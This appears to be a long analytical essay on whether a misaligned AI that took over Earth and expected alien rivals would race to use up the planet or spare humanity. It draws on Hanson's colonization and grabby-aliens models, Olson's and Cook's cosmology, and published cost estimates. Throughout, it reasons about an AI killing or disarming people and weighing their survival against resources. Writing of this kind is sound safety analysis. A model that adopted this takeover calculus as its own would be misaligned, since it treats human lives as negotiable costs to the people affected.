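The simplest case is one where a seed faces the same risk $\mu$ in every light-year of flight. If a colony can launch $N(s)$ seeds after staying $s$ years, about $N(s)\,e^{-\mu x}$ of them survive a flight of $x$ light-years. Flying at speed $v$, the lineage advances at an average speed of

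$$w = \frac{x}{s + x/v}$$

At the very front, an average of one seed from each colony survives. If more survived, the colony could have launched earlier or aimed farther, and a lineage that did so would pull ahead. Setting the number of survivors to one and maximizing $w$ gives the best time to leave:

$$\frac{N'(s)}{N(s)} = \frac{\ln N(s)}{s}$$

The colony should leave when its current growth rate has dropped to its average since landing, so it stays until growth is already slowing. Hanson suggests that the first settlers, if they behaved like those at the front, would also wait for growth to slow before leaving their home system in earnest.

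Colonists who save some of their resources can lose territory to faster rivals without being attacked or even noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony builds 1,024 seeds in 50 years and launches them at half the speed of light, and that half of the remaining seeds fail every ten light-years. One seed should survive 100 light-years, so the lineage advances at 40% of the speed of light. A lineage that keeps a tenth of its resources at each stop launches about 922 seeds, one of which should survive 98.5 light-years. Its average speed is only 0.3% lower, but after a million years it is about 1,200 light-years behind, and the faster lineage owns the stars in between.

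In a second paper from the 1990s, *The Great Filter*, Hanson writes that settlers who travel too slowly, linger too long or don't replicate become outnumbered. The process favors settlers who devote resources to speed, even when the gain is tiny. He compares it to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry skip resources that take too long to develop and don't stay to build structures around stars. Hanson argues that such a wave of colonists could have passed through our part of the universe and left the solar system alone.

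His model therefore predicts that racing settlers use only the resources that support fast growth. For an AI that begins on Earth, these might include existing factories, metal near the surface and the biosphere, all of which are found where people live. They might exclude most of the planet's deep rock, which would be too slow to exploit.

Sandberg disagrees with Hanson about how much of their resources settlers would use up. He calculates that powering an expansion at top speed takes a very small part of the resources it can reach. In a simple contest that helps explain the disagreement, two AIs each own half a galaxy and compete for another, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. Each AI does best by spending half of what it owns, and they end up with equal shares, as they would if both spent a tenth as much. If speed has a ceiling, though, an AI eventually gains no more territory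 by spending more on speed. It could still send more probes in the hope that one gets through first, which Sandberg compares to buying lottery tickets.

### Which property rights would stop the race?

The colonists in Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) race because nobody owns an oasis until someone lands there. Secure ownership of settled oases wouldn't stop the race, since Hanson already assumes that a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. To stop racing, the colonists would have to recognize rights to oases that no one has reached. If each lineage owned a fixed slice of the sky regardless of when it got there, it would gain nothing from its neighbors by hurrying.

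Such rights would be hard to enforce. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion of the paper, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that other colonists in the area could enforce them. Hanson answered that property rights would slow the wave down if they had any effect, so cheats could get ahead of it. The resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Aliens make enforcement even harder, because civilizations can't agree on a border before they know about each other.

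Dai also asked whether the pressure to hurry would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay that way for long, but said someone would need to work out a model. The question matters here because Earth would be deep inside the AI's territory, far from its rivals.

### Does selection apply to a single AI?

Evolution needs variation, traits that persist, and enough generations. A single AI that controls its own copies may not provide the variation, because it can store its goals redundantly and correct errors, so accidental mutations would be much rarer than in animals. Hanson's 2008 chapter considers a similar case, in which a strong central government ensures for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality. Colonization would then be slow if they all wanted it to be.

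According to Hanson, the crucial period for keeping control of colonists begins when interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and innovating, it can send richer and more advanced forces after colonists who disobey. Once growth slows, colonists who have already left are too hard to catch. An AI would therefore need to settle its probes' goals before launching them. This should be easier for a superintelligence designing its own probes than for a government managing people, although the goals of probes that redesign themselves over hundreds of millions of years might still diverge.

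Selection may also have too few generations to work with. Hanson's seeds make many short hops, but Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong earlier described probes that fly directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy. Those probes would reach the end of their range before selection had much time to act on them. *Relativistic Colonization*, a response to that proposal, describes a picture closer to Hanson's as more plausible.

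Selection could still act between civilizations. Those that expand fast will hold more space than slow ones, so the rivals an AI meets will tend to be fast. If the AI knows this, it has another reason to expand fast, but its goals stay the same.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that "locust-like" values, which favor growth and power for their own sake, might outcompete good ones. But an agent with other goals can act as a locust-like agent would at the frontier and pursue those goals behind it. The instructions for doing so would add almost no weight to a probe. In a 2008 chapter, Hanson also allows for colonists who stay behind to develop an oasis, and says that competition selects against this only weakly. An AI that wanted to keep one inhabited planet could therefore act just as a locust-like AI would everywhere else.

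### Naudé's case for speeding up AI

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) bases advice for humans on the expectation of rivals. He argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AIs, and that they would be dangerous for two reasons. They might follow the logic of the dark forest, which favors hiding and so conflicts with rapid expansion. They would also be subject to what he calls the "galactic colonization imperative", because a civilization that stays on one planet eventually runs out of resources, natural selection may favor those that expand, and an aggressor may take empty space nearby.

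The concern about an aggressor matters to the race argument because it also applies to AIs with modest goals. An AI that wanted only one galaxy might still claim many more as a buffer.

Naudé recommends that humanity speed up AI development as a precaution. He reasons that people may eventually be helpless against an alien AI unless they have advanced AI of their own, which would give them at least a small chance of survival. But he also cites Hanson's estimate that we should meet an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. Spending an extra century on making AI safe would use up one five-millionth of that time. A misaligned AI built in haste could kill everyone long before it met any aliens. Naudé's advice would make more sense if hostile aliens were likely to arrive within a few centuries, but he gives little reason to expect that.

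Naudé warns that his arguments may reflect human biases. Evolution did not shape AIs as it shaped us, and alien AIs might cooperate, avoid each other or study the galaxy from a distance. This weakens any claim that alien AIs must be aggressive, but it does less to weaken the argument from choice, since an AI whose goal takes unlimited resources has a reason to compete for them whether or not it evolved.

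### Three reasons the biosphere might not survive

In 2024 the writer plex published *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?*, which argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would also destroy the rest of nature. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, replied under the name jaan with the three arguments for this view that he found most convincing.

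His first argument was that a fast-running AI would value the atoms on Earth much more than atoms elsewhere because they are close by. Another commenter thought this was the best of his three arguments, but suspected that it attributes human impatience to the AI. That may be true if the argument is only that a fast thinker hates waiting. But even a perfectly patient AI could value nearby atoms more, because it can use them to build machines that build more machines. This depends on whether a larger start leads to a larger territory in the end.

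Tallinn next argued that distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so the AI will take material from the Sun to power a quick departure. He noted that this somewhat conflicts with his point about nearby atoms. The argument also doesn't depend on aliens. The other commenter found it plausible, but replied that an AI that cared even a little could use fairly few resources to preserve some version of the biosphere, including humans, while it took the Sun apart.

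Finally, Tallinn cited the grabby aliens argument. In Hanson's model, a grabby civilization expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds, and stops only where it meets another. Humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history, and Hanson explains this by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon leave no room for new ones to evolve. Tallinn took our early appearance as strong evidence that the universe won't remain compatible with biological life for long.

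A commenter asked how this followed, since the model implies that expanding civilizations will divide up the universe and that new biological ones will stop appearing, but doesn't cover what happens to existing biological ones. Tallinn answered that a typical moment in the universe's history may not contain observers like us, and added that he might be confused about this. The reply was that "observers like us" means people who have not yet found out how early they are, which mostly means people living before any AI takeover. Our early date would then be evidence that few such civilizations arise later, but would have no bearing on whether an existing species survives after building AI.

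This reply seems right. An AI from Earth that fills a billion light-years of space prevents new civilizations from evolving just as thoroughly whether it keeps one inhabited planet or kills everyone, so the two cases are the same in Hanson's model.

### From fast expansion to the loss of Earth

An AI could be sure it was in a race and still leave Earth alone. It could take apart Mercury and the asteroids, surround the Sun with collectors that let some light through to Earth, and launch probes at top speed in every direction. The race would give it a reason to use up Earth early only if Earth's matter or energy were a bottleneck, the time gained mattered at the distant frontier, and working around the planet took a lot of time or resources.

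At first, Earth is a bottleneck because all the factories, mines and launch sites are there. This may not last long. Earth has about half of the rock in the inner solar system but only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about 22 times as much energy as lifting it off the Moon.

Waste heat also limits how much industry Earth can hold. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, an industry that warmed the surface to about 300 degrees Celsius would use only about one part in 200 million of the Sun's output. An AI that wanted to keep growing would have to move into space anyway.

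One reader of plex's post doubted that an AI could use most of the planet, because Earth is mainly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and the AI would first run out of other elements that machines need. That shortage might leave the deep rock intact, but people could still die, because mining the crust for scarce elements could ruin the surface.

Even if using Earth let the AI start sooner, the benefit at the frontier could be small. When machines double in number at a steady rate, starting with a thousand times as many saves only about ten doublings. Starting the expansion that much earlier keeps the frontier ahead by a fixed distance. Hanson's thrifty colonists lose a little at every stop, so they keep falling further behind, but an AI that spares its home planet loses time only once. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues, 2021) estimates that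 we could meet expanding aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, so a delay of a few years would be a tiny part of the time available.

The result is similar in a contest for a galaxy. If one AI spends a small fraction $\epsilon$ less than its equally matched rival, its share of the galaxy falls from one half by about $\epsilon/4$. Leaving one planet unused therefore matters only to the extent that the planet would have been a significant part of the AI's fuel.

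An AI could also claim territory without consuming it. Sandberg notes that most of the value of the universe's resources may come from using them in the far future, and that using them too early could yield $10^{30}$ times less. A colder universe will allow more computation from the same energy. An AI that accepted this would claim galaxies as quickly as it could, use only the resources it needed to expand at that speed, and save the rest.

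### What defenders of the race argument can answer

Defenders can point out that even a tiny share of a huge number of galaxies is a lot. If using Earth gained the AI one billionth of ten billion galaxies, that would be ten galaxies, and an AI with no reason to spare humans would take the galaxies. This is correct, but *But why would the AI kill us?* reaches the same conclusion without any rivals. The AI's ability to bypass Earth while racing shows only that, if it had some reason to spare humans, such as its reputation, it could do so without giving up the race. Defenders need to show that sparing Earth would set the AI back so far in the race that this reason no longer outweighs the loss.

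They have a better answer for the AI's first months or years, when Earth limits how fast it can expand. Waste heat from fast-growing industry could make the surface unlivable before much of that industry had moved to space. To avoid this, the AI would have to limit its growth on Earth or move its factories early. It would also have a reason to hurry during this period because humans might build a second superintelligence, but that reason has nothing to do with aliens.

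A small lead can decide everything between closely matched groups that start from the same place at the same time. In Sandberg's simplest case, the group with slightly more resources takes every target. But alien civilizations start far apart and probably millions of years apart. If two frontiers approach each other at nearly the speed of light, starting a year later moves the AI's border back by only about half a light-year. Two AIs that emerged on Earth within months of each other would be much closer to Sandberg's case, and they would have far more reason to fight over the planet's factories and fuel than an AI expecting aliens would have.

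## Cosmological models of when an AI from Earth would meet rivals

Under the grabby aliens model, an AI from Earth could meet expanding aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Nobody has detected an alien civilization, so Hanson and colleagues fit the model to indirect evidence: the timing of a few events in Earth's history, when humans appeared, and the absence of anything in the sky that looks artificial.

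### The three numbers in the grabby aliens model

In the model, grabby civilizations start at random places and expand in every direction at the same speed, and none can start in space another already holds. Three numbers determine how the universe fills up: how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time, how common civilizations are, and how fast they expand.

The first number comes from the idea that life must get through $n$ hard steps, such as the origin of life and the appearance of complex life, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If step $i$ takes $a_i$ years on average, the chance of finishing all of them within $T$ years is about

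$$P(T) \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

With $n$ steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by $2^n$, which is 64 for six steps. Medical researchers use the same mathematics for cancer, because a cell becomes cancerous only after several rare mutations.

On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps and the time left over at the end all have about the same average length, even if some steps are much harder than others. Earth's habitable period lasts about 5.4 billion years, so with $n$ steps each interval should average about $5.4/(n+1)$ billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four steps. Life took perhaps 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Two intervals from one planet are weak evidence. The model also applies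 the power law to whole galaxies, where the law is only a rough approximation.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations from today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They treat humanity's time and place as a random draw from those at which grabby civilizations start. If such civilizations were much more common, one would probably have taken our galaxy already, and if they were much rarer, most would start long after today. This reasoning gives the birth rate to within about a factor of two, and it doesn't require humans to become grabby.

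Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light, because humans see no sign of them in the sky. In their model, grabby civilizations already hold 40% to 50% of the universe. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, more than three quarters of civilizations could see a neighbor's territory from the day they started, and it would usually look much larger than the full Moon.

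### Why humans would appear so early

The main argument for believing in grabby civilizations is that humans seem to have appeared earlier than expected. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some two thousand times as long. If planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, hard steps make those planets by far the most likely places for it, and most of it should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

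If grabby civilizations exist, a selection effect would explain why humans seem to have evolved so early. New civilizations can evolve only in space that grabby ones haven't yet filled, so humans are early only compared with the civilizations that would evolve later if that space stayed empty.

### How long the AI would wait and what it would get

With six hard steps, the middle half of civilizations meet a neighbor between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years after they start, and one in a hundred meets a neighbor within 19 million years. With twelve hard steps, those times fall to between 0.19 and 0.88 billion years for the middle half and 6 million years for the one in a hundred.

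Expansion speed makes little difference to how long civilizations wait before meeting each other. Faster civilizations have to be rarer and farther apart to be consistent with humanity existing at today's date, so they have farther to travel before they meet. An AI therefore can't tell from its own top speed how soon it will meet another civilization.

Each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, most of them small. Hanson and colleagues estimate that the Milky Way has as many stars as a thousand average galaxies, so each civilization gets as many stars as 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways. The civilizations that start first usually get the most.

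### Olson's models and what an empty sky can show

Before the grabby aliens model, the physicist S. Jay Olson had worked out how expanding civilizations would fill the universe. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, borrowed the mathematics that physicists use for bubbles of a new phase spreading through the early universe. Civilizations start at random and grow as spheres at a constant speed $v$. At time $t$, the share of space that none of them has filled is

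$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{4\pi}{3}\int_0^t f(s)\,R(s,t)^3\,ds\right), \qquad R(s,t) = v\int_s^t \frac{du}{a(u)}$$

Here $f(s)$ is the number of civilizations that start at time $s$ per unit of space and time, $R(s,t)$ is the radius that one could have reached by $t$, and $a$ is the factor by which the universe has expanded. The quantity after the minus sign is the average number of civilizations that could have reached a random point, and the exponential turns this average into the chance that none has.

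In Olson's basic example, civilizations expand at half the speed of light and are extremely rare, with one appearing every billion years in a cube of space 4.6 billion light-years on a side. Yet they hold 88% of the universe today, and they became visible from almost everywhere more than a billion years ago. We see none, so the example cannot describe our universe.

It doesn't rule out another of his examples, in which civilizations are half as common, expand at 94% of the speed of light, and take 800 million years after reaching a galaxy to change it visibly. They hold 98.8% of the universe but are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space.

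Fast expanders are hard to see because anyone within sight of them has usually lost their galaxy already. At any past moment, the civilizations whose light could have reached us by now started within some distance $r$ of us. Those that started within $(v/c)\,r$ would already be here. An empty galaxy therefore leaves only this fraction of the volume in which a visible civilization could have started:

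$$1 - \left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^3$$

The fraction is 88% at half the speed of light, 27% at 90% of it, and 3% at 99% of it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expressed the idea in the title of a blog post about Hanson's model, *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life* (Olson, 2017) calculates, for 81 scenarios, how many civilizations humans should expect to see. Olson set the civilizations' birth rate by assuming how late humans arrived compared with others at our stage. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations at cosmological distances* (Olson, 2016) calculates how much of the sky their territories should cover. The table gives results for one model of how often habitable planets produce civilizations. "Late" means two standard deviations later than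 average.

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Visible civilizations, average arrival | Visible civilizations, late arrival | Sky covered, average arrival | Sky covered, late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57 | 1,800 | 11% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 67 | 2.3% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 13 | 0.72% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 3.5 | 0.18% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.68 | 0.016% | 0.51% |

If the average number of visible civilizations is $m$, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-m}$. Assuming humans arrived at the average time, that chance is practically zero if civilizations expand at one tenth of the speed of light, 67% at half, and 98% at nine tenths.

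Olson assumes that expanding civilizations exist and asks how common they could be, so his results don't establish that they exist. He also assumes that a planet can produce intelligent life only between about 4.5 and 6 billion years after it forms. Under that assumption, humans arrived only slightly early even if no civilization ever expands, so his models don't independently support Hanson's argument from earliness.

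### What searches have found

A galaxy whose inhabitants use most of its starlight should glow in the infrared, because the energy they use ends up as waste heat. In the largest search that Olson describes, published in 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for this glow in about 100,000 nearby galaxies. They found no civilization that uses more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight.

Olson concludes that this probably rules out scenarios in which humans arrived late and civilizations expand slowly. The search provides much less evidence about the other scenarios, because in nearly all of them the closest visible civilization would be at least 250 million light-years away, and often billions. The search would also have missed a civilization that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight.

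Olson suggests searching small patches of sky to much greater depth. If any territories are visible, the nearest probably covers about 1% of the sky, so a modest number of deep, narrow surveys could find one. An AI with large telescopes in space could do this quickly. But in every scenario with expansion at nine tenths of the speed of light, the average number of visible civilizations is below one, however far the AI looks. If the AI can expand at that speed, it should expect others to do so too, and finding nothing would be only weak evidence that it has no rivals.

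### The dispute over which observers we should expect to be

Hanson's argument treats humans as a random draw from a group of civilizations, and the answer depends on the rule for making the draw. Tristan Cook tested this with two rival rules in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022).

Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all possible observers. This favors theories on which more observers find themselves in your position. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group. This favors theories on which observers like you make up a large share of that group, even if very few such observers exist.

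With the first rule, Cook found less than a 0.1% chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. With the second, which Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, he found a chance of 64%, 85% or 92%, depending on his prior assumption about how common life is. He therefore did not reproduce their main conclusion when he used their rule.

The self-sampling assumption favors theories on which humans didn't arrive unusually early. Grabby civilizations could make our arrival date typical, but so could planets around long-lived stars being unable to support advanced life, even if there were no aliens. Cook's calculations mostly favor the second explanation. In one test, he started with only a 0.3% probability that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, and the calculation raised it to 55%.

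Cook also thinks Hanson and colleagues may have made an error by switching comparison groups partway through their argument. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they show that humans are early by comparing humans with civilizations on all planets, including very long-lived ones. If they used the first group throughout, humans wouldn't be especially early. If they used the second, the timing of human evolution would suggest fewer hard steps, and humans' earliness would be less puzzling.

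The objection is serious, but Hanson and colleagues have an answer to the alternative explanation. The usual reasons for ruling out planets around small, long-lived stars include flares and one side of the planet always facing its star. These count against life that develops as it did on Earth, but much less against life on a planet covered by ocean, for example. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether planets around small stars are habitable. Cook accepts that if they certainly can support advanced life, grabby civilizations are probably on their way. An AI could investigate this by studying planets in our own galaxy, long before it could expect to find a distant civilization.

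For the two arguments about humanity's fate, the dispute matters less than the uncertainty about whether aliens would learn how the AI treated humans and care about it. Cook's summary puts the chance that the AI could ever reach a grabby civilization at near certainty under the first rule and about 15% under the second, which changes the chance of a reward, $p$, by a factor of about seven. Any estimate of the chance that aliens would learn and care could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

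Cook describes one simulated universe that fits observers like us especially well. About 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they expand at 80% of the speed of light. They already hold 22% of space. A civilization from Earth would probably first see another in about 1.5 billion years, and would end up with about 0.1% of the space that its light could reach. The chance that light from a grabby civilization reaches Earth within the next century is one in twenty million.

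The AI might also disagree with us about how often civilizations go on to expand. The self-indication assumption makes humans more pessimistic about the chances of civilizations at our stage, because many of them can exist only if few expand. Cook finds that the assumption divides the prior probability of each success rate by that rate, which favors low rates. But an AI that is about to expand is one of the few that succeed. If it counts only AIs in its own position, low success rates lose this advantage because they produce fewer such AIs. It would still expect rivals, but it would have less reason than we do to think that civilizations usually fail.

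### Do civilizations expand, and would we notice?

Only a civilization that expands could take territory from the AI. Hanson and colleagues argue that species and cultures on Earth have tended to spread into unused territory, and that even if only a few civilizations did so in space, they would affect the universe far more than all the rest. Olson adds that a civilization which has filled its galaxy already has the technology to reach others and has shown that it wants distant resources. If the inhabitants of just one of its hundred billion solar systems wanted to go further, they could send a self-copying probe. His results hold if about one in ten galaxy-spanning civilizations expands beyond its galaxy, but would need revising if only one in a thousand did.

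Olson's argument is plausible for civilizations that have filled a galaxy, but it doesn't establish how many get that far. A misaligned AI that seeks unlimited resources is one of the more likely candidates to fill a galaxy. If alien civilizations often build such AIs, the rivals that an AI from Earth meets would be misaligned AIs too.

Civilizations that stay at home could still matter to the reputation argument as observers. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, if each lasts a million years, there must be more than a thousand of them for every grabby civilization before we should expect even one to be active anywhere we can currently see. To expect one to be active in our galaxy now, the ratio must exceed ten million to one. The AI might pass the homes of many such civilizations as it spreads, but most would be extinct, and the survivors would have little to offer an AI that controlled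 thousands of galaxies.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding questions a different assumption, that expanding civilizations visibly change the territory they hold. *Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) describes civilizations that expand widely but leave galaxies looking natural. They let life evolve inside their territory and intervene only to stop newcomers from becoming as powerful as they are. They might stay quiet to study young civilizations, to keep their scattered colonies from diverging, or to hide from hostile neighbors.

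One objection is that a single faction could break the silence and start using the stars. Vinding replies that a much larger majority could hunt down the defectors, and that the first civilization to expand could impose its policy across a billion light-years. Another objection is that quiet civilizations would expand more slowly because they forgo the energy of whole stars. But they may expand just as fast if a ceiling on speed makes the extra energy useless.

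Vinding also argues that quiet rulers would allow far more observers like us to exist than grabby civilizations would, so the self-indication assumption strongly favors quiet rulers. This supports the idea only if one trusts that assumption, and the same reasoning would favor almost any story with very many human-like observers. The model doesn't explain why humans appeared early unless the rulers eventually stop new life from evolving. Vinding suggests that they might do this once they meet rivals, or that humans may not be early.

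If quiet civilizations can expand unseen, one could be here already. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Vinding (2023) argues against being more than 99.99% sure that none are near. He examines three grounds for such confidence: that advanced aliens are extremely improbable, that they couldn't get here, and that we would have noticed them. He thinks people overstate all three. For example, aliens who came to gather information might stay hidden. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) argues that academics should stop treating the idea of aliens active on Earth as taboo. He thinks advances in biology have made it unlikely that complex life is rare in our galaxy, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's six hard steps.

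These arguments make it harder to dismiss nearby aliens, but they provide little evidence that any exist. We would observe nearly the same empty sky whether aliens were hidden or absent, so observing one does little to show which is true. A participant in the forum discussion *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* takes the grabby aliens model as a strong reason to doubt that many aliens are hiding. The model is evidence against large numbers of quiet civilizations that stay at home, provided a fair share of civilizations become grabby. But it assumes that expanders are visible, so it can't be evidence against quiet ones.

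### Three scenarios

Humans may be alone in all the space an AI could reach, which is the most likely case if Cook's self-sampling results are right. This case supports neither argument, because there would be no aliens to reward the AI for sparing humanity or to take territory before the AI reached it. The expansion of the universe would still give the AI a reason to hurry.

The AI couldn't be sure that it was alone, so each argument would still have some force. With a one in a hundred chance of rivals, the expected reward for sparing humanity and the extra pressure to race would both be a hundredth of what they would be if rivals were certain. But the sunlight and matter that humans use are worth the same to the AI whether or not rivals exist, so doubt about rivals tends to be bad for humans.

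The AI should also weigh each possibility by how much it could gain. In Cook's crowded universe, it ends up with about a thousandth of what its light could reach, whereas alone it could take a large part. If sparing humans delayed its start, most of the expected loss would probably come from the possibility that the universe is empty, in which case no one would ever reward it for sparing them. This weakens the reputation argument even though the AI would not be racing anyone.

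In the grabby aliens model, an AI from Earth would meet rivals after hundreds of millions to billions of years. Both the reputation argument and the race argument depend on such rivals, but this scenario supports the reputation argument more. The AI would meet civilizations large enough to offer it something valuable, and a delay of a few years would be a very small fraction of the time before they met. Under the race argument, the AI would still have reason to expand fast, but less reason to use up Earth.

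An empty sky also suggests that expansion is fast, which makes it harder for aliens to learn what happened to humanity. If the AI meets a rival after expanding for 200 million years at 99% of the speed of light, the rival could have seen only the first 2 million years of events on Earth, though that is easily long enough to see whether the AI wrecked the planet.

**Rivals already nearby.** If quiet aliens are watching the solar system, the reputation argument becomes much stronger, because they can see for themselves how the AI treats humans and respond at once. The race argument becomes weaker, because an AI can't outrun a civilization that already holds the surrounding galaxies. According to Vinding, the aliens would also stop it from becoming their equal.

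But aliens who have watched human history without interfering have let wars, famines and plagues happen. An AI might infer that they don't much care what happens to humans and would object only if it tried to leave. That would give it a reason to be careful about expanding, but not a reason to treat humans kindly.

The race argument would be strongest if a nearby rival had not yet arrived but soon would. If its probes were a few decades from the solar system, the AI might need every factory and every ton of metal on Earth. This is very unlikely under the models. Cook finds a negligible chance that a grabby civilization becomes visible or reaches Earth within the next thousand years, even under the assumption that makes aliens most common. He adds that a civilization whose light has already reached us, but which our telescopes have missed, may pose a greater risk.

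## Estimates of what sparing Earth would cost in a race

To spare Earth, the AI would have to give up some sunlight, matter and time. Published estimates put the total loss below a billionth of everything the AI could ever obtain, with nearly all of it due to the lost time. None of these estimates includes rivals expanding toward the AI, which is the case that matters to the race argument.

### Sunlight and matter

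In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere for Earth would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. That fraction applies only while the AI has one star. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates a total output of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts for the stars in all the space that a civilization starting now could affect. Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so an AI that took everything it could reach would give up about five parts in 10³⁰ of that output by leaving Earth its sunlight.

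The loss of matter would be almost as small. The same region contains at least 10²¹ stars, so an AI that had already launched its probes could leave humans the whole solar system and lose at most one part in 10²¹. Guarding people would also take little power. If the AI assigned ten guards to each of eight billion people, and each guard used as much power as a human body, they would need about two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

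Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault was meant to show that an AI won't necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. He adds that even if Arnault spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before he had done three billion of them, and there are many more than three billion things he could do. One reader made the reputation argument in reply, saying the right question is whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out.

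Another reader objected to counting only the sunlight. Once an industrial economy is taking Earth apart, air and food are no longer freely available and take a lot of resources to produce. An AI willing to give up a little to keep humans alive might not be willing to give up that much. The objection is fair, and the more careful estimates focus on how much the AI would have to slow down to keep Earth livable.

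### How long would the delay be?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a reply to Soares that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He thought that developing slowly enough to keep Earth habitable would delay it by closer to a month than a year, or by hours or days if AI progress is as abrupt as MIRI expects. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison.

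Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs will eventually have. The loss would be larger for preserving Earth than for keeping people in shelters, but he thinks it would probably still be less than a billionth. It might be about a trillionth if the AI kept people only as uploads, meaning it scanned their brains and ran them as software.

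Neither of them derived the month from a model of industry. The faster the AI's machines multiply, the shorter the delay. Suppose protecting Earth's surface forces the AI to start expanding into space with a thousandth of the machines it could otherwise have had. It then needs ten more doublings to catch up, which takes ten years if its machines double every year and a month if they double every three days.

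Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks people are unlikely to let an industrial explosion kill them as a side effect without fighting back. If he is right, an AI could lose more time fighting people than it would lose by leaving room for them, though only if it hasn't already disarmed them.

By Greenblatt's figures, sparing Earth would take more resources than storing people as uploads, so an AI acting for its reputation would spare Earth only if the extra reward it expected from aliens for living people outweighed the difference. Suppose aliens would give it a reward worth 1% of its resources for a habitable Earth and 0.9% for uploads. If sparing Earth takes an extra billionth of its resources, the chance of being rewarded has to exceed one in a million for the additional 0.1% to be worthwhile. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that some aliens might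 even prefer a pristine copy of humanity to a population that had changed for millions of years in poor conditions. To earn a reward from those aliens, the AI would store uploads even if sparing Earth took no resources.

### Is a billionth a small amount?

Some readers of Greenblatt's post objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. One compared the AI to a shopper who likes peaches best and apples a little. Unless he wants variety, he spends all his fruit money on peaches. An AI that cared slightly about humans might likewise prefer other uses for the galaxies it would lose by waiting. Another commenter pointed out that the AI might care slightly about a vast number of things, and that humans would have to compete with all of them.

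Greenblatt answered that by "slight caring" he means being willing to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. He accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged wouldn't care about humans in this way.

The objection is a good one against relying on an AI's kindness, but it is much weaker against the reputation argument, because the reward would also be galaxies. An AI that wants only peaches will still give up one peach now if it expects a thousand later.

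### What it takes to launch the probes

If the AI needed most of a planet to launch its expansion, sparing Earth could delay it considerably. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Their standard payload is a 30-gram self-copying machine, carried on a probe with fuel for braking. Launchers such as electromagnetic guns, powered by a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, accelerate the probe at the start.

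If the probes brake with fusion rockets, each weighs 15 metric tons and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Launching two probes to each of 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output. Together, the probes would weigh about as much as a rocky asteroid 2.6 kilometers across. With antimatter rockets, the probes could weigh 5 kilograms and travel at 99% of the speed of light. Many would hit dust on the way, so the AI would send 40 to each galaxy. It could launch enough for four billion galaxies in under two and a half hours.

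A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that more energy early on would let an AI send more probes sooner, before galaxies moved out of reach. Earth's sunlight would add very little. Leaving a gap in the swarm to let it through would lengthen the six-hour launch by about ten microseconds. With a payload of 500 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, a fusion-powered launch would take 11,400 years, and the gap would add less than three minutes.

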